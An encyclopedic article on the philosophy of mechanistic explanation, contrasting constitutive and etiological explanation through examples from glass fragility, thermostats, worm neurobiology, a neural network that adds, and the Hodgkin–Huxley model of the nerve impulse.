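# Constitutive and etiological mechanistic explanation

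## Three questions about one capacity

The two main forms of mechanistic explanation are constitutive and etiological. A constitutive explanation describes how a thing's parts and their activities together give it a capacity or make up its behaviour. An etiological explanation identifies the earlier causes that brought about the capacity or behaviour. The philosopher Wesley Salmon named the two in 1984, and the names are now standard in the philosophy of biology and neuroscience. Someone who asks "Why can this animal find its way home?" may want either kind of explanation, and evidence that answers the question in one sense can leave it unanswered in the other.

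In *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, Petri Ylikoski uses the fragility of a glass to distinguish constitutive from etiological explanation. He asks how the glass became fragile, what makes it fragile, and why it broke.

The question of why the glass broke is about an event, such as a hammer blow or a singer holding a high note nearby. The question of how it became fragile is also about the past, though usually a more distant past, and the answer describes the process that made the glass fragile rather than tough. For example, chilling the hot surface quickly with jets of air produces tempered glass, which is several times as strong as glass that has cooled slowly. The question of what makes the glass fragile is about the glass as it is now. The answer describes its molecules and the bonds between them, and would be the same however the glass had come to have that structure.

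Two of Ylikoski's questions are about causes, and the other, "What makes it fragile?", is about composition. The two kinds are easy to confuse in everyday English, because "Why is the glass fragile?" can mean either "How did it become fragile?" or "What makes it fragile?" If someone wants to know about the glass's molecular bonds, a true account of how it was manufactured is the wrong kind of answer, which Ylikoski calls a category mistake. To avoid this, he recommends spelling out the alternative that the questioner has in mind. Someone who asks why this glass is fragile when the tumbler beside it is tough is comparing two capacities, and wants to know about composition. If the question is instead why the glass came out fragile on Tuesday when Monday's batch came out tough, the comparison is between two courses of events, and the answer should give causes.

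Fragility is a capacity, a fact about what the glass would do if something hit it. A glass can have that capacity for a century in a cupboard and never break. People also assume ordinary surroundings when they talk about capacities. They are right to say that an iron bar is not fragile, even though a sufficiently cold bar would probably break under a hammer.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the same two questions about memory: how children develop the capacity to recall episodes from their lives, and how human beings encode such episodes. An account of the development might cite the growth of the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, two connected brain regions, along with the way parents interact with their children. An account of the encoding breaks the capacity down into working parts and describes what each part does. The hippocampus may well appear in both accounts,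 since the first can cite its growth and the second its current activity. The kind of explanation therefore can't be identified just from the things it mentions.

### Triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske named the two causal answers in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). His stock example is a thermostat that turns on a furnace when the room cools to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop in temperature is the *triggering cause* because it sets off something the system was already able to do. One can also ask why a drop in temperature turns on the furnace rather than something else or nothing. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, answers that for a home thermostat, the cause is the past movements of the person who set it up. Those movements are the *structuring cause*, the earlier event or process that gave the system its capacity.

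Dretske gives a human example alongside the thermostat. A duke stands up because the queen has entered the room. Her entrance is the triggering cause. The structuring cause, in the passage that *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes, explains "why the internal representation has this effect rather than some other effect". Here, it explains why the duke's belief that the queen has come in makes him stand rather than, say, leave the room.

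*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) gives an example that separates the two causes more clearly. You are at a friend's house on a warm day and the garage door opens. The heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and sent current to the door's motor. You could follow every step in any amount of physical detail and still not know why anyone had wired a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps an open door cools the house or lets the dog out in hot weather, or perhaps someone wired it as a joke.

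As Ludwig points out, a structuring cause is itself a triggering cause of the system's being set up as it is. The cooling of the molten glass triggered a change in the material, and it counts as a structuring cause only relative to the later breakage. The distinction between structuring and triggering causes therefore does not imply two sorts of causation, and both causes belong to etiological explanation.

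Dretske's usage is less consistent than the thermostat example suggests. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) gives moving a computer mouse as the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and "hardware and programming conditions" as the structuring causes. But the hardware and program are present while the cursor moves, so they look more like an answer to "What makes the computer able to do this?" than to "How did it become able?" The three questions are distinct only if the structuring cause is the building and programming of the computer, and the resulting hardware and software belong to its composition.

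### Phenomena, mechanisms and components

A glass has little internal activity, but philosophers developed the distinction for sciences that study systems with a great deal of it. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Neuroscientists know how this works from start to finish. Touch-sensitive neurons in the head turn the mechanical push into an electrical signal. Chemical messengers such as glutamate help carry the signal through networks of neurons to motor neurons, which make muscles contract in a pattern that drives the worm backwards.

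The backing-up is the *phenomenon*, the behaviour or capacity to be explained. A *mechanism* consists of entities whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for a phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives this minimal definition as the widely accepted one. In the worm, the entities are neurons and muscle cells, and their activities include signalling and contracting. The organisation includes which cells connect to which and the order in which things happen.

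A mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some phenomenon. Craver and colleagues insist that each of the worm's behaviours, such as turning when touched, has a mechanism, but that the worm as such has none. The phenomenon also determines which parts are components, because a *component* is a part that, with its activity, contributes to it. *The requirements of mechanistic explanation* gives the example of a car that accelerates. The engine, the accelerator and the gas tank are components of that mechanism, while the mud-flaps and the windshield wipers are only parts of the car. If the phenomenon were the car's keeping its windshield clear in the rain, the wipers would be components and the gas tank would be a marginal case at best.

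A *constitutive explanation* explains a phenomenon by its components and their organisation. An *etiological explanation* explains it by the earlier causes that led to it. (Ylikoski holds that constitutive explanations are strictly about capacities, while Craver usually writes of behaviours; "phenomenon" covers both.) For the worm, the constitutive explanation describes its neurons and muscles and how they are organised, and the etiological explanation describes how the worm came to have them through evolution and development.

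The word "responsible" in the definition of a mechanism covers both kinds. A mechanism may be responsible for a phenomenon by producing it, as a sequence of events produces its last stage, or by underlying it, as the worm's working neurons underlie its retreat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a balloon that expands as it warms. The etiological explanation is that its temperature rose. The constitutive explanation is that its molecules now have more kinetic energy on average and together press harder on the skin. The etiological explanation is good even though it leaves out the molecules, just as smoking explains a case of lung cancer whether or not the explanation includes what smoke does to lung cells.

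### Where the distinction came from

For much of the twentieth century, the leading account of explanation, which Carl Hempel developed most fully, was that to explain something is to derive it from a law of nature. But one can derive something from a law without explaining it. For example, one can derive from the ideal gas law that a gas will expand when heated, but the law only describes what gases regularly do and doesn't explain why they do it.

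Robert Cummins proposed an alternative in his 1975 article "Functional Analysis". He explained a system's capacity by breaking it down into simpler capacities and showing how the system exercises the whole capacity by exercising the simpler ones in an organised way. For example, a factory can assemble a complicated product because each worker on the line can do one simple job and the jobs come in the right order. Ylikoski regards this as pioneering work on constitutive explanation, though Cummins did not use that name.

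The name comes from Salmon's *Scientific Explanation and the Causal Structure of the World* (1984). As Craver and colleagues summarise Salmon's view, to explain an event is to know its place in the causal structure of the world. One can trace the causes that led up to the event, which is the etiological aspect of explanation, or lay out the causal structure inside it, which is the constitutive aspect. Salmon worked out the etiological aspect at length but wrote only a few brief remarks about the constitutive one.

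Philosophers who studied biology took up the neglected constitutive aspect. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver published the best-known early definition, which describes a mechanism as entities and activities organised so as to be "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to termination conditions". Later definitions dropped the regularity requirement to include mechanisms that work only once or occasionally. The 2000 definition also fits a process with a beginning and an end more easily than it fits a standing capacity, so the constitutive aspect still needed its own account.

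Craver, a former student of Salmon's at Pittsburgh, offered one in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). There, explanation means "decomposing systems into their parts" (quoted in *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*) and showing how the organisation of the parts gives rise to the phenomenon. Craver meant this as a standard for neuroscience as well as a description of it. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini 2025) reports his view that a good constitutive explanation describes "all and only" the relevant components and features of their organisation. This demanding standard requires some way to find out what is relevant.

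### Woodward's test for causes

Craver could draw on a test for causation that James Woodward had set out in 2003. The test for whether X causes Y is to change X by an *ideal intervention* and see whether Y changes. An ideal intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X.

A barometer's needle falls before storms reliably enough to forecast them. You can test whether the falling needle causes the storm by opening the case and pushing the needle down with a finger. The finger overrides the air pressure that normally sets the needle, and it could affect the weather only through the needle. If you also decide when to push by tossing a coin, so that you are not more likely to push when a storm is already on its way, the intervention is ideal. Pushing the needle brings no storm that was not already coming, so the needle is not a cause of the storm.

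Lowering the air pressure over the whole county would be a bad way to run this test. The needle would fall and a storm might well arrive, but the lower pressure could have caused the storm independently of the needle. The change would be a fair test of whether low pressure causes storms. Nobody can actually carry it out, but Woodward's account requires only that the storm would respond if the pressure changed in the right way.

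This test applies easily to both causal questions about the glass. Stopping the hammer keeps the glass whole, and cooling the molten glass differently can make it tougher. The test is harder to apply to composition, because a change to the bonds in a glass is itself a change to the glass. Craver's attempt to adapt Woodward's test to parts and wholes has drawn objections for this reason.

### The same questions about a neural network

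A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its *weights* are the adjustable numbers it uses in these calculations for every input, and its *activations* are the numbers it computes from them for one particular input. *Training* sets the weights by running the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusting each weight a little in the direction that reduces the network's errors.

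Suppose a network has learned to add, and it outputs 61 when given 27 and 34. Why did it output 61? The triggering cause is the input, since the network would have output 62 if given 27 and 35. How did it become able to add? The structuring cause is the training, and an etiological explanation would identify which examples or features of the procedure made the difference. What makes it able to add? The answer has to describe the weights and activations that now contribute to addition and how they work together. "Why can the network add?" can mean either of the last two questions, an ambiguity it shares with "Why is the glass fragile?", and "because it trained on a million sums" only explains how the network became able to add.

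The weights belong in both explanations because training produces them, as cooling produces the bonds in the glass, and the present capacity consists in them. An engineer can read every weight exactly, which no neuroscientist can do with the connections in a human brain. But by Craver's standard, a list of all the weights is not a constitutive explanation until someone has worked out which of them are components of the mechanism for adding, and what those components do.

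## What each kind of explanation explains, and by what relation

Ylikoski writes the two kinds of explanation as a pair of formulas. The etiological one is about an event:

*Event e happened in circumstances R because of events c₁, …, cₙ and the way they were arranged in space and time.*

The constitutive one is about a capacity:

*System S has capacity k in circumstances T because of its components s₁, …, sₙ and their organisation O.*

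Suppose a torch came on at nine o'clock because someone had put in a fresh battery that afternoon and pressed the switch at nine. The order of the two events is part of the explanation, because if the switch had already been on, the torch would have lit up in the afternoon. An explanation of the torch's ability to light instead describes how its battery, switch and bulb form a circuit. The same parts loose in a drawer can't light anything, which is why the formula includes organisation as well as components.

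The formula should also include the circumstances, which are sometimes the interesting part. An electric drill left inside a nuclear reactor can cause a major disaster, but Ylikoski remarks that it would be foolish to study that ability by looking inside the drill.

The formulas look alike, and it would be easy to think that "because of" means the same in both. For Ylikoski it stands for causation in the first and for constitution in the second, and these are different relations:

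| | Causation | Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Relata (what it relates) | Events, such as a blow and a breakage | Properties: a system's capacity, and the capacities and organisation of its parts |
| Time | Takes time | Takes no time |
| Direction | Causes explain effects | Parts and their organisation explain the capacity |
| Distinctness | Cause and effect can be separate things | The system is not separate from its parts |

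The entry on time concerns the relation between the glass's structure and its toughness. The glass becomes tougher as soon as its structure has changed, although the heating and cooling that change the structure take time.

Not everyone would accept the table's entry on direction. Baumgartner and Casini say Craver understands constitution as a two-way relation in which wholes and parts make a difference to each other. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, call the relation symmetrical, in that a change in the parts shows up as a change in the whole, and a change in the whole is also a change in at least some of its parts. This is compatible with the table if the symmetry only concerns what changes along with what, because the parts can still explain the capacity without the capacity explaining the parts. Ylikoski reads Craver as describing how scientists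 find components, and sees a conflict only if Craver also meant to say what constitution is. Craver and colleagues have since confirmed that the 2007 account was about evidence.

### Why a capacity is not identical with its basis

Constitution closely resembles identity because it takes no time and relates things that are not separate. But Ylikoski argues that a capacity is not identical with its *basis*, his term for the parts and their organisation. A glass and a china cup are both fragile, but they have different molecular structures. If fragility were identical with both structures, the structures would have to be identical with each other, which they are not. Philosophers use the term *multiple realisation* for the same capacity having different bases in different things, or in one thing at different times, as when someone replaces the bulb in a torch with a light-emitting diode.

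The argument works for capacities taken one at a time. A complete list of what a particular torch can do would include how far it rolls, how well it conducts electricity and at what temperature its case melts. Very few other arrangements of parts could do all of that. For the complete list, Ylikoski is willing to say that having those capacities is just having that basis. The longer the list, the fewer alternative bases are possible, and he suspects that the long debate over multiple realisation in the philosophy of mind may come from people failing to say which capacities they mean.

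Multiple realisation shows that fragility as a kind isn't one molecular structure, but it doesn't rule out that *this* glass's being fragile is the same fact as its having these bonds. Some philosophers of mechanisms identify particular phenomena with particular mechanisms, and multiple realisation alone does not refute their view.

A more cautious claim is that capacities *supervene* on their basis, meaning that two systems in the same surroundings cannot differ in what they can do unless they also differ in their parts or organisation. Ylikoski thinks this is correct but not very informative, because supervenience describes what varies with what without specifying which depends on the other. He compares the difference between supervenience and constitution to the difference between correlation and causation.

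Ylikoski thinks constitution has a direction because systems are made of their parts. The battery and the bulb could exist without the torch, but the torch could not exist without any parts, though it could do without this particular battery. This seems right for parts considered as objects, but a component is a part together with its activity. A muscle cell may survive in a dish without doing what it did in the muscle, in which case the part has outlived the whole but the component has not. So the direction of explanation probably needs further support. Ylikoski finds some in a comparison with causes. We explain effects by their causes partly because we can use causes to bring about effects, and similarly we put parts together to get a system with the capacities we want.

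### Can a part cause its whole?

If a part could cause the whole it belongs to, constitution might turn out to be a special case of causation. Most philosophers of mechanisms deny that a part can cause its whole, and they often cite a rule of the philosopher David Lewis. In the simplest version of Lewis's analysis of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. This needs a restriction, because someone who had not said "good" would not have said "good morning", even though saying "good" is part of saying the greeting and doesn't cause it.

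*Causation as Influence* (Lewis 2004) requires that a cause and its effect be distinct events, which means that they must not overlap and neither may imply the other. For example, speaking a whole sentence does not cause speaking its first half, and speaking does not cause speaking loudly. The postscripts to Lewis's earlier paper *Causation* define two events as distinct if they are not identical, neither is part of the other, and they have no part in common. It follows that the entire history of the world, taken as a single event, has no causes or effects, although all causation occurs among its parts. The rule only forbids an event to depend causally on itself, or on an event that overlaps it, directly. Lewis did allow an event to cause itself through a second, distinct event, as in a time travel story.

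Craver and colleagues apply the rule to a nerve impulse, which is a rapid rise and fall in a neuron's voltage. The impulse can't cause its own rising phase, because that phase is already part of it. The rising phase causes the fall that follows, but it doesn't cause the impulse as a whole, since it would then have to cause itself.

Craver and Bechtel reach the same conclusion from other common assumptions about causes. On some theories, a cause passes something physical to its effect, such as energy or a mark. A part cannot pass such a thing to the whole, because the whole already has it. A scratch on a car's door, for example, is already a scratch on the car. Timing is also a problem. If parts and wholes influenced each other instantly, each would have to change before it could change the other, so neither could go first. Craver and Bechtel admit that none of these arguments is decisive,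 since one could adopt a looser notion of causation. But they argue that nobody needs to, because ordinary causation and constitution together cover everything that people use part-whole causation to explain.

To show this, they first define a *level*. One thing is at a lower level than another only if it is a component in the mechanism for something the other does, so being smaller is not enough. There is nothing puzzling about a virus killing a general, because the virus is a small but ordinary cause and not a component of the general.

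A harder case is Hal, who starts to play tennis. His muscle cells soon use more glucose, and the natural explanation is that he started playing. This looks like *top-down causation*, in which a whole acts on its own parts. In Craver and Bechtel's account, nerve signals make Hal's muscles contract, and the cells get the energy for this by converting the molecule ATP into ADP. The additional ADP takes up phosphate at the end of the chain of reactions that breaks down glucose. This lets the earlier reactions proceed, and eventually another molecule of glucose can enter the chain.

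Each of these steps is ordinary causation between one part of Hal and another. The activity where his nerves meet his muscles partly constitutes his tennis playing, and it also causes the changes in his cells. Beyond these two relations, there is no further causal relation between the playing and the cells. Craver and Bechtel call such a combination of constitution and same-level causation a *mechanistically mediated effect*.

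They treat apparent bottom-up causation in the same way. When a heart attack kills a general, the heart stops delivering oxygen, which causes other tissues to stop working. The general's death consists in those tissues having stopped working, so it is not a further effect of their stopping. They also mention a cookbook that rightly explains that microwaves speed up the molecules in food, but wrongly adds that the molecules then rub together and produce heat by friction. The heat is the motion of the molecules, so no further step is needed to produce it.

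Some philosophers resist the rule or its application. *Can parts cause their wholes?* argues that the usual objections to part-whole causation fail because, for each condition that a cause and its effect supposedly have to meet, either some causes and effects don't meet it or some parts and wholes do. Its example is the 2007 collapse of Bridge 9340, a highway bridge in Minneapolis. The example is appealing because it is natural to describe the first failure in a collapsing structure both as the cause of the collapse and as its beginning. A defender of Lewis's rule would answer that the first failure caused the rest of the collapse. That answer is adequate only if "the rest of the collapse" can always replace "the collapse" without loss.

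*Mechanisms and Downward Causation* accepts the division into a causal and a non-causal part but argues that the account must be changed to handle apparent cases of top-down causation. Krickel (2017) goes further in *Making Sense of Interlevel Causation in Mechanisms from a Metaphysical Perspective*, where she reconstructs the argument against causation between levels in ten steps and rejects its conclusion. Her reasons depend on what sort of thing a phenomenon is, which philosophers of mechanisms disagree about.

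### Capacities or behaviours

Ylikoski prefers "capacity" to Craver's "behaviour", which can mean either a capacity or an event. For example, a worm's backing up can be something worms are able to do or something a particular worm just did.

Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, argue that the phenomena constitutive mechanistic explanations explain are not capacities. On the usual definition, a mechanism consists of things that are actually doing something, whereas a thing can have a capacity and never use it. An idle muscle's capacity to contract is explained by further capacities, such as the capacity of its internal stores to release calcium. An explanation that mentions calcium flowing and filaments sliding past each other explains an actual contraction instead. They add that biologists want to explain the process of contracting, not the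 muscle's disposition to contract.

In Kaiser and Krickel's own account, a phenomenon is an object engaged in a process, event or state, such as a muscle fibre contracting or a neuron firing. The object differs from the mechanism because it can contain things that aren't part of the mechanism, as a muscle fibre contains many things that play no part in contracting. A mechanism can also extend beyond the object. The mechanism of a neuron's firing, for example, includes ions outside the cell, so they require only that most of a mechanism's components be inside the object.

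Ylikoski distinguishes constitutive from etiological explanations by what they explain, with the former explaining capacities and the latter events. Kaiser and Krickel hold that both kinds can explain events, and instead distinguish them by when and where the mechanism operates. A constitutive mechanism operates during the phenomenon and mostly inside the object involved, whereas an etiological mechanism operates beforehand and can be anywhere. For example, if brown mice have become common in a population because predators overlook them, the etiological explanation cites the plants that the mice live among and earlier encounters with predators.

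Kaiser and Krickel's first objection to the view that mechanisms explain capacities is weaker than it looks, because it depends on how they define a mechanism. They concede that if mechanisms could include the capacities of parts, mechanisms could explain capacities. Their second objection is about what scientists want to explain. Ylikoski has a good reply to this, which is that cognitive neuroscientists rarely care what one animal did on one occasion and mostly want to know how animals of that kind can perceive or remember. In practice, the two views differ about systems at rest. Ylikoski allows a constitutive explanation of what a motionless worm can do, while Kaiser and Krickel hold that there is no constitutive mechanism until the worm does it.

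In later work, Krickel argues that philosophers have used the term "constitutive explanation" for several things. She distinguishes four types of mechanistic explanation, two etiological and two constitutive.

An *output explanation*, the standard etiological kind, explains an effect by the mechanism that causes it. For example, scientists explain why a neuron released a chemical messenger by describing the events that led to the release.

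An *input-output explanation* explains how an input leads to an output. Krickel's example is how a neuron's release of its messenger changes when the neuron's inputs change. Krickel counts this kind of explanation as etiological, though one might expect it to be constitutive because Craver sometimes describes phenomena in this way. The mechanism causes the output, operates after the input and before the output, and has no components that are parts of either. An input-output explanation differs from an output explanation only in that one of the causes is labelled the input.

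A *filler explanation* starts with a name for a process that nobody understands yet. "Protein synthesis", for example, might at first mean only whatever happens between two strands of DNA separating and new proteins appearing. Biologists then find out which entities and activities are involved, and identify protein synthesis with that mechanism.

A *dimensioned explanation* accounts for how a certain object does something. Krickel's examples include how a muscle contracts and how a mouse finds its way in the Morris water maze, a pool with a platform hidden under the surface. In the maze example, the phenomenon is the behaviour of the whole mouse, and the mechanism is only part of what is going on in the mouse. The name comes from an older debate about whether a property and its basis belong to the same individual (the "flat" view) or to two different ones (the "dimensioned" view).

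The two constitutive types differ in whether they imply *reduction*, the claim that a phenomenon is nothing over and above its mechanism. Filler explanation implies reduction because it identifies the phenomenon with the mechanism, so someone who knew everything about the mechanism would know everything about the phenomenon. Dimensioned explanation doesn't imply reduction, because some facts about the phenomenon don't follow from a description of the mechanism. For example, one can't infer from a description of the mouse's navigation mechanism whether the mouse gets tired as it swims or which pool it swims in. The mechanism also can't navigate by itself, as the mouse can.

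Filler and dimensioned explanations also differ in whether they allow causation between levels. In a filler explanation, what the mechanism does at a given moment just is what its components do at that moment. If the mechanism causes a component to do something at the next moment, that is only some components acting on another, not causation between levels. In a dimensioned explanation, the mouse's turning left is something the mouse does, and it could cause activity a moment later in the hippocampus, a component of the navigation mechanism. Lewis's rule does not forbid this, because the turn and the later activity do not overlap.

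Krickel uses this opening, though she has to modify the definition of a level slightly. Craver and Bechtel could reply that Hal's case already covers it. The left turn consists of leg and head movements, which change what reaches the mouse's eyes, and signals from the eyes reach the hippocampus. If that account leaves nothing out, the causation is again between parts. So the disagreement is about whether the mouse's turn is anything more than what its parts are doing at the time. Craver's own writings support both answers. His discussion of the navigating mouse fits the dimensioned type, but Craver and colleagues write that the higher-level activity "just is" an organised collection of the parts' activities, which fits the filler type.

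### What the two kinds have in common

Causation and constitution are different relations, but causal and constitutive explanations face many of the same problems, and Ylikoski thinks the same ideas can help with both. The most important problem is relevance, since only a little of what happened before an event helps explain it, and only some of a system's parts help explain any one of its capacities.

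Naming the alternative, as with the fragile glass and the tough tumbler, also helps to select what is relevant. Philosophers call questions that name an alternative *contrastive*. Suppose you and a friend have the same model of laptop, but yours is much slower at heavy computing tasks. You want to know why yours is slow rather than fast like your friend's. The two machines have the same keyboard and the same kind of hard drive, so these can't explain the difference, even though neither laptop would be much use without them. Anything that differs is a candidate, but the sticker on one of the laptops doesn't affect computing speed. Your friend's laptop also has twice as much memory, which explains the difference.

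For Ylikoski, the general form is *a rather than a\* explains b rather than b\*, given background U*. For the laptops, *a* is your amount of memory, *a\** is your friend's, *b* is being slow and *b\** is being fast. The background is everything the two machines share, along with their surroundings. In a causal case, the background is the part of the history the two outcomes share. The philosopher J. L. Mackie gave the example of asking what made the difference between an occasion when there was an explosion and others when there wasn't. Oxygen was presumably present on all of them, so it belongs to the background, and a spark might be the cause.

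What counts as background therefore depends on the question. If you were comparing your laptop with one that had no hard drive, the hard drive would become relevant. A constitutive explanation can also usually treat the surroundings as fixed, but an explanation of how a system develops cannot, because the system and its surroundings keep affecting each other.

Both kinds of explanation also face a regress. Every cause seems to have an earlier cause, and every part seems to have smaller parts. If we had to explain the facts an explanation cites before it could explain anything, we would need to reach a first cause or a smallest part, and there may be neither. Ylikoski answers that an explanation requires only that the facts it cites be true. The difference in memory explains the difference in speed even if nobody involved knows how a memory chip works. This stops the regress, but it doesn't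 settle how far back or how far down one should go to answer a given question.

Absences can matter in both kinds of explanation too. A missing part may explain why a machine can't do something, as a missed warning may explain an accident. A part can also contribute by stopping another part from interfering. A car's immobiliser prevents the engine from starting, and a chip in the key turns the immobiliser off. The chip doesn't drive the engine, but without it the car and key together would lack the capacity to start the engine.

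The last parallel is redundancy. If each bullet from a firing squad is enough to kill, the prisoner would still have died if any one soldier had missed. The constitutive version is a system with two mechanisms for the same capacity, such as a nuclear power plant with backup safety equipment. Engineers build in such backups on purpose, but redundancy makes research harder. Someone who disables one mechanism and sees no change might conclude that it contributes nothing, when the other mechanism has kept the capacity going. For both cases, Ylikoski advises working out the whole network of dependencies instead of relying on a single test of whether one thing would have occurred without another.

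## The action potential: what a nerve impulse is made of and what brings it about

An action potential, or nerve impulse, is a brief swing in the voltage across a neuron's membrane. It travels along the axon, the long fibre that carries the neuron's signals to other cells. The physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how it happens in the giant axon of the squid, which can be half a millimetre across, wide enough to slide an electrode down the inside. Their mathematical model is in Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*. Philosophers still disagree about whether the model explains the impulse or only describes it.

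### From rest to recovery

The inside of a resting axon is negative compared with the outside. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, gives a typical resting voltage of −60 to −70 millivolts (mV). Huxley (2002) recalls that the squid axons he and Hodgkin first measured were at about −45 mV at rest and +40 mV at the peak of the impulse. There is more sodium outside the cell than inside, and more potassium inside than outside. Both are positive ions, which are atoms with a positive electric charge. They cross the membrane through channels, proteins with a pore that can open and shut. Most of the sodium and potassium channels are shut at rest.

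A signal from another neuron, or an experimenter's shock, makes the inside less negative. If the change is small, more positive charge leaves than enters, and the voltage drifts back to rest. Above a *threshold*, sodium enters faster than other ions can carry the charge away. This makes the inside less negative still, which opens more sodium channels and lets in more sodium. In squid axons at 6 °C, Hodgkin and Huxley found the threshold about 8 mV above rest.

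Two things end the rise. Sodium channels *inactivate*, meaning they stop conducting even though the voltage is still high. Potassium channels also respond to the rise in voltage, but more slowly. When they open, potassium flows out, carrying positive charge with it. The voltage falls slightly below its resting value, because the potassium channels are also slow to close, and then recovers. During this *refractory period*, a second shock produces a smaller impulse or none. In a cold axon, the spike lasts a few milliseconds and the dip after it about ten more. At 18.5 °C, the whole process is nearly four times as fast.

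### Why the voltage stops where it does

Potassium tends to diffuse out of the axon because there is more of it inside. But as positive charge leaves, the inside becomes more negative and pulls potassium back. The voltage at which the two tendencies balance is the ion's *equilibrium potential*, and the Nernst equation gives its value:

*E = (RT/zF) × ln(concentration outside / concentration inside)*

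Here *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *F* the charge on a mole of singly charged ions, and *z* the charge on the ion, which is +1 for both sodium and potassium. At room temperature *RT/F* is about 25 mV. Textbook concentrations for the squid axon are about 400 millimoles of potassium per litre inside and 20 outside, so potassium's equilibrium potential is 25 × ln(20/400), or about −75 mV. For sodium, with 50 inside and 440 outside, the same calculation gives about +54 mV.

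The voltage moves between these two values. It is nearer to potassium's at rest and moves toward sodium's when the sodium channels open. This explains the positive peak, which Hodgkin and Huxley had first published without an explanation. If the membrane had become leaky to every ion, the voltage would have risen to roughly zero and stopped.

### The Hodgkin–Huxley equation

Hodgkin and Huxley treated a patch of membrane as an electrical circuit in which current can flow by four routes:

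*I = C dV/dt + gK n⁴ (V − VK) + gNa m³h (V − VNa) + gL (V − VL)*

*I* is the total current through a square centimetre of membrane, and *V* is how far the voltage is from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which acts as a capacitor. *C* is the membrane's capacitance, and *dV/dt* is how fast the voltage is changing.

The second term is the potassium current. *gK* is the greatest conductance the membrane can have for potassium, *n⁴* is the fraction of it available at the moment, and *V − VK* is the distance from potassium's equilibrium potential, which drives the flow. The third term does the same for sodium, with *m³h* as the available fraction. The last is a small leak of chloride and other ions, whose conductance stays constant. (Hodgkin and Huxley counted inward current as positive and a rise in voltage as negative. Textbooks now do the opposite,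 but the equation looks the same.)

The variables *n*, *m* and *h* lie between 0 and 1. Each moves towards a value that depends on the voltage, at a speed that also depends on the voltage. For *n* the rule is

*dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn*

where α and β are rates that change with voltage, and *m* and *h* follow rules of the same form. At rest *n* is about 0.32, so only about 1 per cent of the potassium conductance is available, and the corresponding figure for sodium is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent. Suppose the voltage now jumps by 100 mV. From the published rates for 6.3 °C, *m* climbs towards its new value with a time constant of about 0.13 milliseconds, whereas *n* climbs and *h* falls with time constants of about 1 millisecond. For a short time, therefore, the membrane conducts sodium well and potassium hardly at all.

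Hodgkin and Huxley got these rates using a *voltage clamp*, which holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current needed to keep it there. They fitted their equations to the clamp records and then used them, without further adjustment, to calculate what an unclamped axon would do. For one axon, they calculated an impulse speed of 18.8 metres per second and measured 21.2. The calculated impulse also had the right general shape, and the equations produced a threshold and a refractory period.

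### Three answers for one impulse

The components of a nerve impulse are the ions crossing the membrane, the channels opening and shutting, and the membrane storing charge. Their organisation includes their timing, since potassium channels that opened as fast as the sodium channels would cut the rise in voltage short. Craver writes that the voltage itself "consists of" a separation of charged ions. If so, there is no further step in which sodium's arrival inside the cell produces the new voltage.

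A triggering cause explains why a neuron fired at a particular moment. In Hodgkin and Huxley's calculations, this could be a shock of 7 mV, where one of 6 mV would have failed. Switching off a current that was making the inside of an axon more negative can also trigger an impulse. While the current flows, inactivation wears off and the potassium conductance drops. The voltage then returns to rest with more sodium coming in than potassium going out, and an impulse starts. A current that raises the voltage slowly enough never triggers an impulse, because inactivation and the potassium conductance have time to increase as the voltage rises.

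The neuron came to have its channels because, as it developed, it made the channel proteins from its genes and put them into its membrane. Evolution explains why it had those genes. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, likewise cite development and natural selection in the etiological explanation of how kidneys regulate the concentration of the blood.

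The neuron's store of ions also has a causal history. Hodgkin and Huxley pointed out that an axon obeying their equations would gradually lose its concentration differences as sodium leaked in and potassium leaked out, so a living nerve must have another process that restores them. Physiologists now know that a protein in the membrane does this by pumping sodium out and potassium in. The equations yield an impulse without including the pump, so its earlier pumping belongs to the etiological explanation, even though the pump sits among the channels and may well be running during the impulse.

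### The rising phase as part and as cause

The rising phase causes the fall that follows it, and voltage-clamp experiments are good evidence for this. When experimenters raise the voltage and hold it there, the sodium conductance rises and then declines, while the potassium conductance rises and stays high. When they return the voltage to rest, both conductances drop, whatever stage they had reached.

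Hodgkin and Huxley found evidence that the time course of the sodium current depends on the voltage across the membrane rather than on the current through it. When they lowered the sodium concentration outside the axon until the sodium current ran outwards instead of inwards, the current followed the same time course at the same voltage. This is close to Woodward's ideal intervention, because the clamp sets the voltage and the change in concentration separates the voltage's effects from those of the current.

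If an experimenter returns the voltage to rest a tenth of a millisecond into the rise, the later fall doesn't happen, as one would expect if the rise causes it. The impulse doesn't happen either, but this is no evidence that the rise causes the impulse. The impulse is missing because most of its first half is missing, and on the usual view a part can't cause the whole that contains it. Both the fall and the impulse depend on the rise, so one has to know whether two events overlap before concluding from such a dependence that one causes the other.

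### Does the 1952 model explain the impulse?

Each side of the dispute can quote a remark by Hodgkin and Huxley. They warned that the success of their equations was no evidence that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes over time. They then said, on the same page, that permeability changes of this kind, in response to voltage, are "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had calculated.

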